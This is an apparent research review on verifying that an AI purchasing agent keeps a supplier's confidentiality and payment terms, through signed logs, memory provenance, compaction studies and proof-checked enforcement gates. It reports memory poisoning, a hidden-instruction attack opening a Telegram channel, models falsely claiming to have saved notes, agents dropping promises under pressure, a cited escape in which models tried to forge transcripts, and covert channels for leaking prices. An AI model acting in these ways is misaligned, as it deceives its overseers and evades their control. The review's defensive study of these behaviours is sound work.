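Making the log complete requires control over the routes out of the system. In Racioppi's design, the tools accept connections only from the logging software. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that remote attestation could prove that the software controlling those connections is the published version, but leave this for future work. Neither method would record information that leaves when an employee photographs a screen.

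### Two logs that both look genuine

The manufacturer could keep two logs that differ only in how long clause A lasts: 90 days in the log it shows the supplier and 30 days in the log it shows an arbitrator. Both logs would have valid links, a valid root and a valid signature. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log operator can give different clients inconsistent views, so clients must treat the log as a trusted third party.

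Two honest readers can detect that the operator has shown them different logs by comparing their signed roots. If the roots differ for logs of the same size, the operator's signatures prove its misconduct. If the logs differ in size, a consistency proof can reveal the split. Exchanging roots in this way is known as gossip. Laurie and colleagues don't define how to do it, so the supplier would have to arrange it, perhaps with its bank or with another of the manufacturer's suppliers.

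Publishing the roots is another option. Agent Flight Recorder regularly posts them to a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. In tests with a forked log, comparison with the published roots always detected the second version, which the internal checks never detected.

The manufacturer could rewrite a record undetected until the batch containing it is published. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. If the purchasing agent generates 20,000 events in 90 days, a batch takes about 11 hours to fill. A firm with so little traffic should publish at fixed time intervals instead of after a set number of events. The supplier should also withhold the cost sheet until it has the timestamp for clause A.

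### When the record becomes a memory

The agent works from a note in its memory, and that note may not be the signed original. Ouyang and Hou describe how false text can enter such a memory with a valid signature. Suppose a rival sends the manufacturer a document stating that the supplier has lifted all confidentiality. The agent summarises the document, saves the summary and signs it with its own key, as it does with every note. When it retrieves the summary weeks later, the signature is genuine, but nothing in the note shows that the claim came from a rival.

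MemLineage deals with this by recording ancestry. Each new memory lists the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much each one influenced the text. Every entry also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for outside ones. A new entry c takes the highest level among the parents p that influenced it strongly enough:

risk(c) = max { risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

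where τ is a threshold. The summary of the rival's document therefore inherits level 3, and the software can refuse to release the cost sheet on the strength of it.

In a scripted test of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped the one in which an unregistered writer had planted the text, but not the two that got false text into memory under a trusted key. Adding the ancestry check stopped all three. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 5 of 20 runs, and a protected one never did. Twenty runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

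The method also depends on tracing influence correctly. If a judge gives the first summary a weight of 0.9, and each further summary 30% less than the one before, the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the software drops the warning at that step and treats the rival's claim as trusted. The same happens if the agent saves a note without listing its sources. Stricter settings close these gaps but also make the software refuse some legitimate actions.

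A true note can also become harder to find. In Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, a memory engine gives every memory a weight w that affects how often it retrieves the memory. After each good or bad outcome, the weight changes to

w′ = w · e^(0.2j),

where j runs from −1 to 1 and summarises the outcomes so far. The engine keeps w between 0.1 and 3. Suppose the manufacturer's system counts it as a bad outcome whenever the note of clause A prevents a deal with a rival. Twelve such outcomes in a row would take the note from a weight of 1 to the minimum. Nobody would have edited a word of the promise.

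MutMem signs each change to a memory's weight and chains it to the previous one, so a verifier can see when the note's weight began to fall and which outcomes caused it. The engine also issues a signed receipt for each search, with a Merkle root that fixes which memories the search returned and in what order. Of the designs described here, MutMem comes closest to showing that the model read clause A. The receipt shows that the memory engine supplied the text, but not whether the model follows it. Saidi also separates integrity from truth, since a false claim can carry a valid signature.

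### What the designs cost

| Design | Gap it addresses | Measured cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandato | Whether the agent had authority | None reported | Suppression of entries before the next timestamp |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Whether others see a different log | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus $2.30 per 100,000 events for publication | Actions that never reach the recorder |
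| MemLineage | Whether a signed memory came from an untrusted source | 214 microseconds per write and 82 per check | Missing or underestimated sources |
| MutMem | Whether someone has changed how readily the agent finds a memory | 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes per change | A stolen signing key |
| *Right to History* | Whether agents can rewrite their own history | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, at about 400 actions a second | An owner with full control of the machine |

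The figures show that neither expense nor storage is a reason to go without a record. At the price Bindschaedler and colleagues project, publishing roots for 20,000 events would cost about 46 cents, and the events would take up roughly 10 megabytes. The figures don't show which design is fastest, because they come from different computers and measure different operations.

The larger burden is organisational. Somebody has to issue keys, replace lost ones, connect the recorder to every tool and keep the underlying documents. A root on a public ledger is useless if the manufacturer has deleted the entry it was supposed to authenticate.

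### Showing one entry and hiding the rest

The manufacturer's log also contains its dealings with other suppliers, which it may have promised to keep secret. A Merkle tree lets it prove one entry without revealing the others, which is called selective disclosure. To prove that clause A is in a log of 80 million entries, the manufacturer hands over the entry and 27 hashes. The hashes don't reveal the neighbouring text unless someone can guess it. If the next entry were a standard offer with only the price missing, the supplier could hash every plausible price until one matched. Including a random number in each entry, like the 16-byte one that Ouyang and Hou use, prevents such guessing.

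Sometimes the supplier will need to read several entries, such as each occasion on which the agent opened the cost sheet. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts every event with its own key. A master secret produces a key for each batch, and the batch key produces a key for each event:

k = KDF(batch key, event number),

where KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. The manufacturer can release the keys for three events out of a thousand, and the supplier cannot work out the rest. If a court orders the manufacturer to surrender a batch key, however, everything in that batch becomes readable. Racioppi takes a narrower approach and replaces only the sensitive values in an entry with hashes, which the manufacturer can open later if it needs to.

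The manufacturer still decides what to disclose. It can prove that 14 entries about the cost sheet are genuine and leave out a fifteenth. If the supplier suspects this, an auditor whom both firms trust has to search the full log.

The supplier also has secrets to protect. Laurie and colleagues note that people can find unadvertised website addresses in public certificate logs. If clause A appeared in a public log as readable text, competitors would learn that the supplier had shown this manufacturer its costs. Only the root, or a hash that nobody can guess, should be public.

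### Who should keep the copy

If the manufacturer holds the only copy of clause A, the log and the signing key, it can replace "90 days" with "30 days", sign the new text, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. Every internal check will still succeed. Zhang's design doesn't defend against an owner with full control of the machine, and Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that others must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems. Zhou's current version uses a single ledger run by a trusted organisation, such as the company that deploys the agents. That suits a company auditing its own agents, but here it would give the manufacturer control of the evidence against itself.

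Provenance fields in the agent's memory have the same weakness, because anyone who can rewrite the memory can also rewrite the fields. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which only a copy of the memory survives. It hides a signal in small choices the agent makes as it writes, such as which of two equivalent phrasings to store. In tests, the researchers recovered the full 40-bit signal from the final memory, while signed labels alone yielded nothing. But the memory's owner holds the secret key, so the method is more useful to an owner identifying its own memory than to a counterparty.

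The agents can also tamper with the log. Brömme cites an investigation into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal security test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. A copy that the agents couldn't reach would have preserved whatever the system had recorded before the tampering, though it would not have prevented the escape.

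The supplier can protect itself against most of this by keeping its own copy of clause A, with both signatures and the timestamp. Nothing the manufacturer does to its own systems can alter that copy, and the supplier can't alter it either, because it doesn't have the manufacturer's key. The copy is enough to establish the terms of the promise, so the supplier doesn't need a log for that. For clause B, the supplier needs little evidence beyond the signed copy and its order book.

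The log is useful for later events: releases, changes to the agent's memory, and each use of the sheet. To cover these, the supplier should collect a signed root every week and a consistency proof linking it to the previous root. Even for a log of 80 million entries, 13 weekly proofs would total less than 12 kilobytes. If the manufacturer can't produce a proof, the supplier knows within a week that something is wrong and can ask for an explanation while the records are fresh.

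If a third party has to settle a dispute between the supplier and the manufacturer, an independent log is more useful than the supplier's private collection of records, because the supplier has an interest in the outcome. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance, but accept that an agreed log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when they have. The supplier and the manufacturer are already negotiating a contract, so they can name a log or timestamp authority in it.

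## Whether the system acts on the recorded promise

The supplier's signed copy of clause A establishes what the manufacturer agreed to, but the purchasing agent works from its own note and may never act on that note. The path from the note to the agent's conduct has six steps, and the promise can be lost at any of them.

| Step | How it can fail for clause A | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
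| Writing | The agent replies "noted" but never calls its memory tool | The missing call, in a log of that turn |
| Storing | A clean-up shortens the note to "supplier pricing is sensitive" | The changed text, by comparison with the signed copy |
| Retrieving | A search for "savings report" doesn't find the note | The search results, if the memory system logs them |
| Placing in context | A summary of a long task leaves the clause out | The gap, if the operator keeps a copy of what the model received |
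| Recognising | The model reads the note but doesn't connect "typical margin" with the sheet | Very little, though the written reasoning may contain a hint |
| Obeying | The model sees that the clause applies and sends the figures anyway | The leak itself, in a test or if a recipient reports it |

The supplier sees almost none of this unless the manufacturer shares its logs, which are much more informative about the first four steps than about the last two.

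Small failure rates add up across the six steps. If each step has a 98% chance of working for the whole 90 days, and any failure leads to a leak, the chance of keeping clause A is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. To meet the supplier's 95% target for this clause, each step would need a 99.1% chance. The calculation is pessimistic because an agent that has lost the note may still keep the information private by default.

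### Promises with nothing behind them

Tang and colleagues call a commitment empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. The agent may lack the means, as when it offers to remember something but has no memory. It may not be running when the time comes. Or it may promise that someone it can't instruct will do something, such as that a colleague will call. Clause B would be empty if the purchasing agent ran only when somebody wrote to it and nobody did before 30 June.

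A promise is unanchored if the agent has a tool to store or schedule it but doesn't call that tool in the same turn.

To measure these faults, the researchers gave four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent. They used five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff.

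When open-weight models had no tools and no information about the runtime, 45.9% of their responses failed. In 37.2% the model made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own. It judged more strictly than human annotators did, and on the most cautious reading the open-weight failure rate was at least 31.5%.

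Adding a scheduler lowered the open-weight rate to 14.8%, but adding a memory lowered it only to 28.8%. Of the responses with a memory available, 10.4% included a claim to have saved a preference when the model had not made the call to save it. A supplier told "I have made a note of that" could likewise be relying on a note that was never saved.

Tang and colleagues report that every model still made some promises without the necessary call, although some made very few. With a scheduler, and excluding replies that mainly asked for missing details, the rate was 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol and zero for Gemma 4 12B. Telling the models what their runtime could do cut failures to 25.0% when they had no tools, but had no effect when they had a scheduler. Having a model rewrite its faulty replies worked better, but only made the replies more honest. None of the fixes got the models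 to make every call they had promised.

A verifier can detect an empty or unanchored promise when the agent makes it, unlike most faults in this chain. The agent's tools, the times at which it runs and the information it keeps between sessions are already fixed, and any anchoring call must come in the same turn. The verifier therefore needs only the configuration and that turn of the conversation, rather than 90 days of observation. The researchers' checker extracts each promise without access to the configuration, then applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent's tools could fulfil it, and looks for the anchoring call.

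Before sending the cost sheet, the supplier can ask for the agent's tool list and the log of the turn in which the agent agreed to clause A. The supplier should also read the text the agent saved, because the checker confirms only that a suitable tool call exists and would pass a note reading "30 days".

### What clean-ups and summaries leave out

Memory systems periodically merge and rewrite their entries, a process called consolidation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. For the supplier, this could mean the agent remembers the price of a bearing but not the promise attached to it. Labelling each stored entry with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

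Keeping every old entry causes a different problem. In tests the same paper cites, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. An append-only log is good evidence for a court, but the agent's working memory has to retire a promise when the supplier releases it or changes its terms.

An agent can also fail to act on a correct entry because of other entries in its memory. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent answered a question correctly when its context held up to eight remembered cases of doubling a number. With twelve or more, it doubled the number when it shouldn't have. This is only one example, but a purchasing agent with dozens of memories of circulating supplier prices might follow that pattern instead of the note.

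In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in compaction, the summarising of long conversations. They placed instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average.

An agent was also asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

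Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted nearly two, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

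In real coding sessions, 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. Wang and colleagues' much lower figure comes mostly from smaller models, and from instructions that appeared once at the start of a long and largely unrelated history. The summaries of the real sessions dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover its goal by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. By that reasoning, clause B is fairly safe, because a half-finished order for 1,000 units would remind the agent of it. Nothing in the agent's ordinary work would remind it of clause A. If each summary independently had a 36.8% chance of dropping clause A, the clause would survive three summaries about 25% of the time. A saved note would still be on disk, but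 the agent would have to reopen it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), the study closest to the supplier's situation, tested whether seven models broke workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs when they weren't given the rule, in none when the rule was in view, and in 30% after the text containing the rule had been summarised once. To confirm that losing the rule from the summary was the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the rule was restored.

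Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the software does not summarise. When the same rule was a memory entry, violations rose by 45 percentage points.

The supplier should therefore ask the manufacturer to put clause A in the system message, or in a protected block that the software reinserts after every summary. Chen's protected block took about 47 tokens and prevented every violation in 189 runs. By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be up to about 1.6%. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' constraints in a separate list, which retained over 90% of them.

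### Acting at the right moment

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to act on something later, and distinguish it from recalling a fact when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested both in language models using the same conversations. For example, a user might mention putting a cello in a taxi's boot and, many messages later, say they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello without being asked.

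When asked directly where the cello was, frontier models answered correctly about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Their unprompted reminders became less reliable as the conversations grew. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave the reminder in 98% of short conversations and 93% of those extended to 40,000 tokens. That 93% fell to 78% when the user's last message also contained an unrelated request. An agent that recites clause A perfectly in an interview may still fail to apply it while preparing a savings report.

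Searching the memory doesn't solve this, because most search tools look for entries similar to the current message. In three of the benchmark's five categories, over 94% of the cues shared no content word with the fact they should have brought up. GPT-4.1 scored 60% with the whole conversation in context and 52% with a search tool. A design that always kept the most important facts in context scored 62%. The request "Summarise this quarter's offers" likewise shares no words with "keep the cost sheet confidential", which is another reason to keep clause A in the system message.

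The setting that produced the best reminders also produced many false alarms. When the user had already dealt with the problem, GPT-5.2 at that setting correctly gave no reminder only 44% of the time. A purchasing agent with this tendency might keep guarding the sheet on day 91, or refuse to use it for the order it was meant to support.

Clause B is closer to the tasks in Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, where an agent lives through a simulated week and has to carry out 81 postponed tasks among other activities. The score is

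F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the tasks done when due, FP the actions taken when they weren't due, and FN the tasks missed. An agent that did 65 of 100 tasks on time and took 35 wrong actions would score 65%. That is also about the average of the eight models in the best of eight set-ups, which let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for changes. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% in that set-up.

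The hardest tasks resemble parts of clause B. No set-up averaged above 50% on tasks announced on one day and due on another, or above 47.2% on tasks that someone had cancelled or changed. When the agent could find the cue only by checking a source such as its email, the best figure was 16.7%. The duty to pay on delivery is such a task if the agent must check the warehouse system to learn that the units have arrived.

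Better memory design helps an agent act on a recorded promise. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of pending intentions and decides separately at each step whether to act on one. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same benchmark from 52% to 76%, though the model still missed about a quarter of the tasks. For clause B, a scheduler that starts the agent on 20 June with the terms in its context avoids much of the difficulty of remembering to act.

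Reminders at the time of action work even within a single answer. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, combined formatting instructions with tasks such as arithmetic problems, using three models and over 8,000 prompts. The extra work reduced compliance by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for instructions to do something at the end, such as closing with a set phrase. It barely fell for bans on certain words or on commas. Emphasising the instruction and repeating it after the task restored compliance to 90–100% in most cases. The study used only six examples of each type of instruction, so the differences between types are tentative.

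This seems to contradict Salle and colleagues, who found that summaries lose prohibitions most often. The results probably differ because Mittal's instructions were always in view. A model can apply a visible ban to every word it writes, but it must act on a closing instruction at one particular point. Clause A may therefore be the easier promise to keep while the agent can see it, but also the more likely to be lost when the software shortens the context.

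### When a manager says to ignore the promise

Suppose the note survives and the agent reads it, but the manufacturer's purchasing manager writes, "Ignore the confidentiality terms and send me the supplier's costs for the sister company." The manager has authority over the agent's work, but only the supplier can release the agent from clause A.

Wei and colleagues' experiments on cancelled promises suggest that many models would give in to pressure to drop a promise. When no policy covered cancellations and the manager of the employee who had received the promise told the agent to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B complied in 97% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol also dropped the promise in 86% of runs when the manager only hinted that it should, compared with 22% when the hint came from a colleague of equal rank.

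The researchers didn't count the cases with direct orders or hints from managers as errors, because without a policy it is unclear whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request. Clause A removes that doubt, but here the manager speaks for the firm that runs the agent, and the supplier is an outsider. The experiments also tested promises to do something, such as book a room. Nobody has measured how readily a model discloses a document when a manager tells it to.

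A written rule about who can cancel helps the larger models. With this rule, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly dropped 1% of promises after messages from colleagues, managers and bots. Qwen3.8-27B dropped 21%, but it also dropped 25% when nobody had cancelled anything.

Wei and colleagues also had agents keep a ledger of their promises. In 42% to 85% of runs without the rule, the agents recorded a cancellation as valid even though it came from someone with no right to cancel. The supplier should therefore not accept an entry in the agent's own memory as proof that the supplier released the agent from its promise.

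The supplier should ask for a rule in the system message that names it as the only party that can release clause A. The agent should also have a way to contact the supplier and an instruction to report any request to set the clause aside. Otherwise the supplier would not learn of the manager's message, whether or not the agent obeyed it. These measures don't help if the manager edits the system message instead of writing to the agent.

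### Running the system with and without the record

The leak test described earlier compares the agent's conduct with and without clause A in its memory. A fuller version could also show where the promise gets lost between the note and the agent's conduct. No published study seems to have run such a test for a promise to an outside firm, so the following is a proposal.

Its parts have precedents. Chen compared conduct with the rule present, absent and restored. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split running agents into copies that were identical except for their saved memory. Blanking the memory lowered the success rate on later tasks by 14.1 percentage points, and swapping in notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. The test for clause A could go like this:

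1. The verifier copies the whole purchasing system, loads the dummy cost sheet and clause A, and runs it through simulated business until the software has summarised the context several times.
2. It splits the system into four copies. One keeps clause A, one has no record of it, one has a note of equal length about an unrelated promise to another firm, and one has clause A with an end date that has already passed.
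3. It puts the same tempting conversations to each copy, with the same random seeds.
4. It counts the leaks and checks the logs to see whether the agent opened the note.
5. It also gives each copy ordinary work, to make sure that the agent still uses the sheet to prepare the order.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer leaks with clause A than in the other three copies | The agent responds to the note and its terms |
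| Fewer leaks with clause A, but equally few with the unrelated promise | Any note about a promise makes the agent more cautious |
| Fewer leaks with clause A, but equally few after its end date | The agent responds to the subject of the note and ignores the date |
| Equally many leaks in all copies, and the agent never opened the note | Retrieval fails |
| Equally many leaks in all copies, although the agent read the note | The agent doesn't recognise that the clause applies, or doesn't obey it |
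| No leaks in any copy | The agent is discreet in these conversations anyway, and the note is untested |

The verifier needs the copy with the unrelated promise because a memory can change what an agent does without guiding it properly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of robots, where a robot's cleared memory filled up again with new observations. Similarly, an agent without the note could rediscover clause A in an old email, so the verifier has to remove every record of the promise.

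A small test can be enough to show that the note has an effect. If the note made no difference, then when only one copy leaked in a pair of matching conversations, it would be equally likely to be the copy with the note or the one without. The chance that five such leaks would all come from the copy without the note is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the agent leaks in 47% of conversations without the note and never with it, about 11 pairs would produce five such leaks on average. If it leaks in only 1 of 200 without the note, the verifier would need about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 conversations, which would cost $240 at the earlier price of 12 cents for a short conversation.

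This requires much less testing than 57,000 clean trials because it answers an easier question. It can show that the note reduces leaks, but not that the remaining breach rate is low enough. The result can also be distorted if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Behaving well in every test, with or without the note, would hide the note's effect, while guessing from the note what the test was about might exaggerate it.

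### The habit of honouring records, and the next model

A file containing clause A affects the agent only because training has made the model inclined to follow such text. In two experiments, models sometimes failed to follow the correct text even when it was in their context. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the lost instruction right after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. In Wei and colleagues' ledger experiment, Llama 3.1 8B recorded 97% of valid cancellations but still carried out the cancelled promise in 24% of runs.

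A model's training can also lead it to keep a promise when the text is missing. In Chen's experiments, summarising increased violations of local rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but increased violations of norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Clause A involves both kinds of norm. The model may withhold the sheet from a stranger out of general discretion, but it needs the record to know the end date and that the finance department is excluded.

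A successor model receives the record of a promise but not the behaviour of the model that made it, and there seems to be no study of how well successors keep their predecessors' promises. The nearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' tests of two Qwen models that differ in version and size. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B often carried out promises that the creditor had directly cancelled, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B never did. But when there was no policy on cancellations, the larger model dropped promises without checking after 64% of messages from people or bots with no right to cancel them, compared with 18% for the smaller one. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one would give a manufacturer a more capable agent but make clause A less secure.

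Models also differ in how much of the record they keep when summarising. In Salle and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules from each summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Some operators use a separate, cheaper model to write summaries, and changing that model alone can cause the system to break a promise. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. There were only 15 runs of each, but the gap is large enough for the supplier to ask for notice of any change to the summarising model as well.

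The note should make sense to a system that took no part in the negotiation. If the note says "I agreed to keep this quiet", that system has to guess who "I" is and what "this" refers to. A better note repeats the fields of the signed record and states that the manufacturer remains bound whichever model it uses.

Testing with and without the record is a suitable way to screen a successor before it is put into use, as long as the test gives the model the record in the same way the manufacturer will in practice. A model that honours clause A in its system message may ignore the same words in a memory file.

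## Enforcing the promise from outside the model

Running the system with and without clause A shows how much the note changes the agent's conduct, but the manufacturer has to repeat that test for every new model. An enforcement gate avoids most of this work. It is software outside the model that blocks any action that would break the agreed terms. If the agent can act only through the gate, even a hostile agent cannot do anything the terms forbid, so the supplier has to examine the gate rather than the model's dispositions.

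### A proof for every action

The most fully worked-out design of this kind comes from Ciliberto and colleagues. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The procedure goes like this:

1. The two sides write a formal contract in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Some terms must hold at every moment: the agent commits at most 2,000 euros including fees, sends the passport only to the consulate, and books only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract also states a goal (three booked nights and a granted visa) and a deadline of 30 days.
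2. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox whose software both sides have checked by remote attestation. The Airlock holds the passport and 300 euros in escrow, which is money set aside until the agent has done the work. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools.
3. Whenever the agent calls a tool, it attaches a proof that the call keeps to the terms. The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.
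4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the call. If not, the agent receives an error message and can try another proof or another action.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family can't veto the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline comes first, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

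The proof has to cover every outcome that the tool's description allows, including ones the agent doesn't expect. Let C(s) mean that situation s complies with the contract. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the description, call i in situation s could lead to situation s′, either during the call or at its end. The agent must prove

C(s) ∧ D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

for every s′ and for every s that fits what the agent can see. It must also prove that the description allows at least one outcome, since otherwise a call that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically.

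Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for 1,000 euros, with a fee of up to 50. The total can't exceed 1,950 euros, so the proof is simple arithmetic. If the fee could reach 150 euros, no proof exists, even if the hotel rarely charges that much.

In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the rating is at least 7, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, a malicious email prompts the agent to try sending the passport to a false address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can't recognise greed or fraud, but it can block both calls because the agent has no valid proof for either.

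The general guarantee follows by induction. The contract starts in a compliant situation, and every permitted step from a compliant situation leads only to compliant situations. The terms therefore hold until the contract closes, whatever agent is inside. Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

None of this ensures that the agent gets anything done. An agent that can't find a proof, or doesn't look for one, leaves the job unfinished. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future tests to determine what resources finding proofs would take and how often agents would find them in time.

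### What the supplier still has to trust

| Part | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the gate | An open network connection lets the agent email the cost sheet directly |
| Tool descriptions | They cover everything the tools can do | A payment tool charges a fee that its description omits |
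| Wording | Keeping to the terms gives the supplier what it wanted | The contract accepts delivery of the wrong parts |

The checker is probably the safest of these, but it can still fail. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof-checking systems for bugs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of something false. The search found no such error in Lean's official checker. Running each proof through two independent checkers would reduce the risk further.

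Isolation is harder to maintain on an ordinary office network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an attack in which the security group Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram. A purchasing agent that could open such a connection could send out the supplier's prices without going through the gate. Information could also reach the company that runs the model. If the Airlock sends the agent's text to an outside service, that service receives whatever the agent has read, so clause A has to state whether the service counts as "nobody".

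A tool's description must stay accurate even when something goes wrong. A payment service may take the money before its confirmation arrives, so the tool must record each instruction before sending it. Otherwise, if the connection failed between the two steps, the records would show less than was spent. The parties also have to agree on what a record means. "Booking confirmed" may mean that the hotel once issued a confirmation or that it still holds the room, and a later cancellation makes only the second false.

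Ciliberto and colleagues give an example of a badly worded contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every call could pass and the trip would still be useless. They suggest using AI agents to search for such cases before anyone signs, and having the parties list every remaining assumption and name who is responsible for it. The supplier could ask the Airlock's host to take responsibility for isolation and the bank to take responsibility for unexpected charges.

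### Clause B: paying from escrow

A gate suits clause B because the clause's terms are quantities, dates and bank accounts. If the 1,000 units cost 400 euros each, the manufacturer puts 400,000 euros in escrow before the supplier sends the cost sheet. The contract's goal is an independent carrier's record that the 1,000 units have arrived, and proof of that record releases the money to the supplier. Payment then doesn't depend on whether the agent remembers the promise or still has a reason to keep it.

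The contract should use the Airlock's control routine, which can act without the agent. The routine could place the order on 29 June if the agent has not done so, or pay the supplier a fixed sum at the deadline. The contract should not copy the travel contract's refund rule, which protects the family if the agency fails to do the work. In this case the manufacturer is the party that might not act, and a refund rule would let it recover its 400,000 euros by letting 30 June pass without an order.

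The proof covers the carrier's record, not the contents of the boxes. If the carrier reports 1,000 units but the boxes hold the wrong parts, the gate still pays. To prevent this, the parties can name an expert when they sign, such as an inspector who examines 20 units, and make the expert's verdict part of the goal.

Escrow also ties up money. At 6% interest, holding 400,000 euros for 90 days costs about 5,900 euros. Splitting the order into four deliveries of 250 units would tie up only 100,000 euros at a time, but the supplier would have security for only the current delivery.

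### Clause A: keeping the cost sheet from the agent

A rule about sending documents is easy to write. Let Sent(s) be the list of pairs showing which document has gone to which recipient. The contract requires

Sent(s) ⊆ Allowed,

which means that every pair in the list must be among the permitted ones. If the only permitted recipient of the sheet is the purchasing agent, no proof exists for sending it to a rival. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) writes its disclosure rules in a similar form, specifying which class of data may go to which destination.

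However, instead of sending the sheet, an agent that has read it can write a new email saying that the bearing costs "a little over 43 euros". The rule permits this email because it is a different document. Paraphrases are as hard to define formally here as in a proof about the model itself. Ciliberto and colleagues note that *Alignment Contracts* leaves the meaning of permitted messages outside its formal guarantee. In their own travel example, the problem doesn't arise because the passport's contents never reach the agent.

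The supplier could keep the cost sheet from the agent in the same way. The manufacturer doesn't need to see every line to know whether the price is fair. The supplier could send the encrypted sheet to the Airlock, where a separate model with a fixed prompt would check whether the listed costs plus a 15% margin justify the price. The purchasing agent would receive only a yes or a no. The parties must fix the question in advance, because an agent that chose its own questions could find any cost below 1,024 euros, to the nearest euro, with ten questions that each halve the range.

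If the agent has to read the sheet, the gate can block every outgoing channel except the one to the supplier. A paraphrase then does no harm, since the supplier already knows the figures. A second agent that never sees the sheet would deal with rivals, contractors and the finance department, and the first agent could not message it.

Partial restrictions are much weaker. Suppose the agent may send rivals only a standard request for a quotation, with a choice of ten delivery dates. Each date can stand for one digit, so the agent can communicate any price below 1,000 euros to the cent in five requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists word choice, bid amounts and timing among the signals agents could use to communicate covertly. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, but a guarantee that holds for any agent has to cover it.

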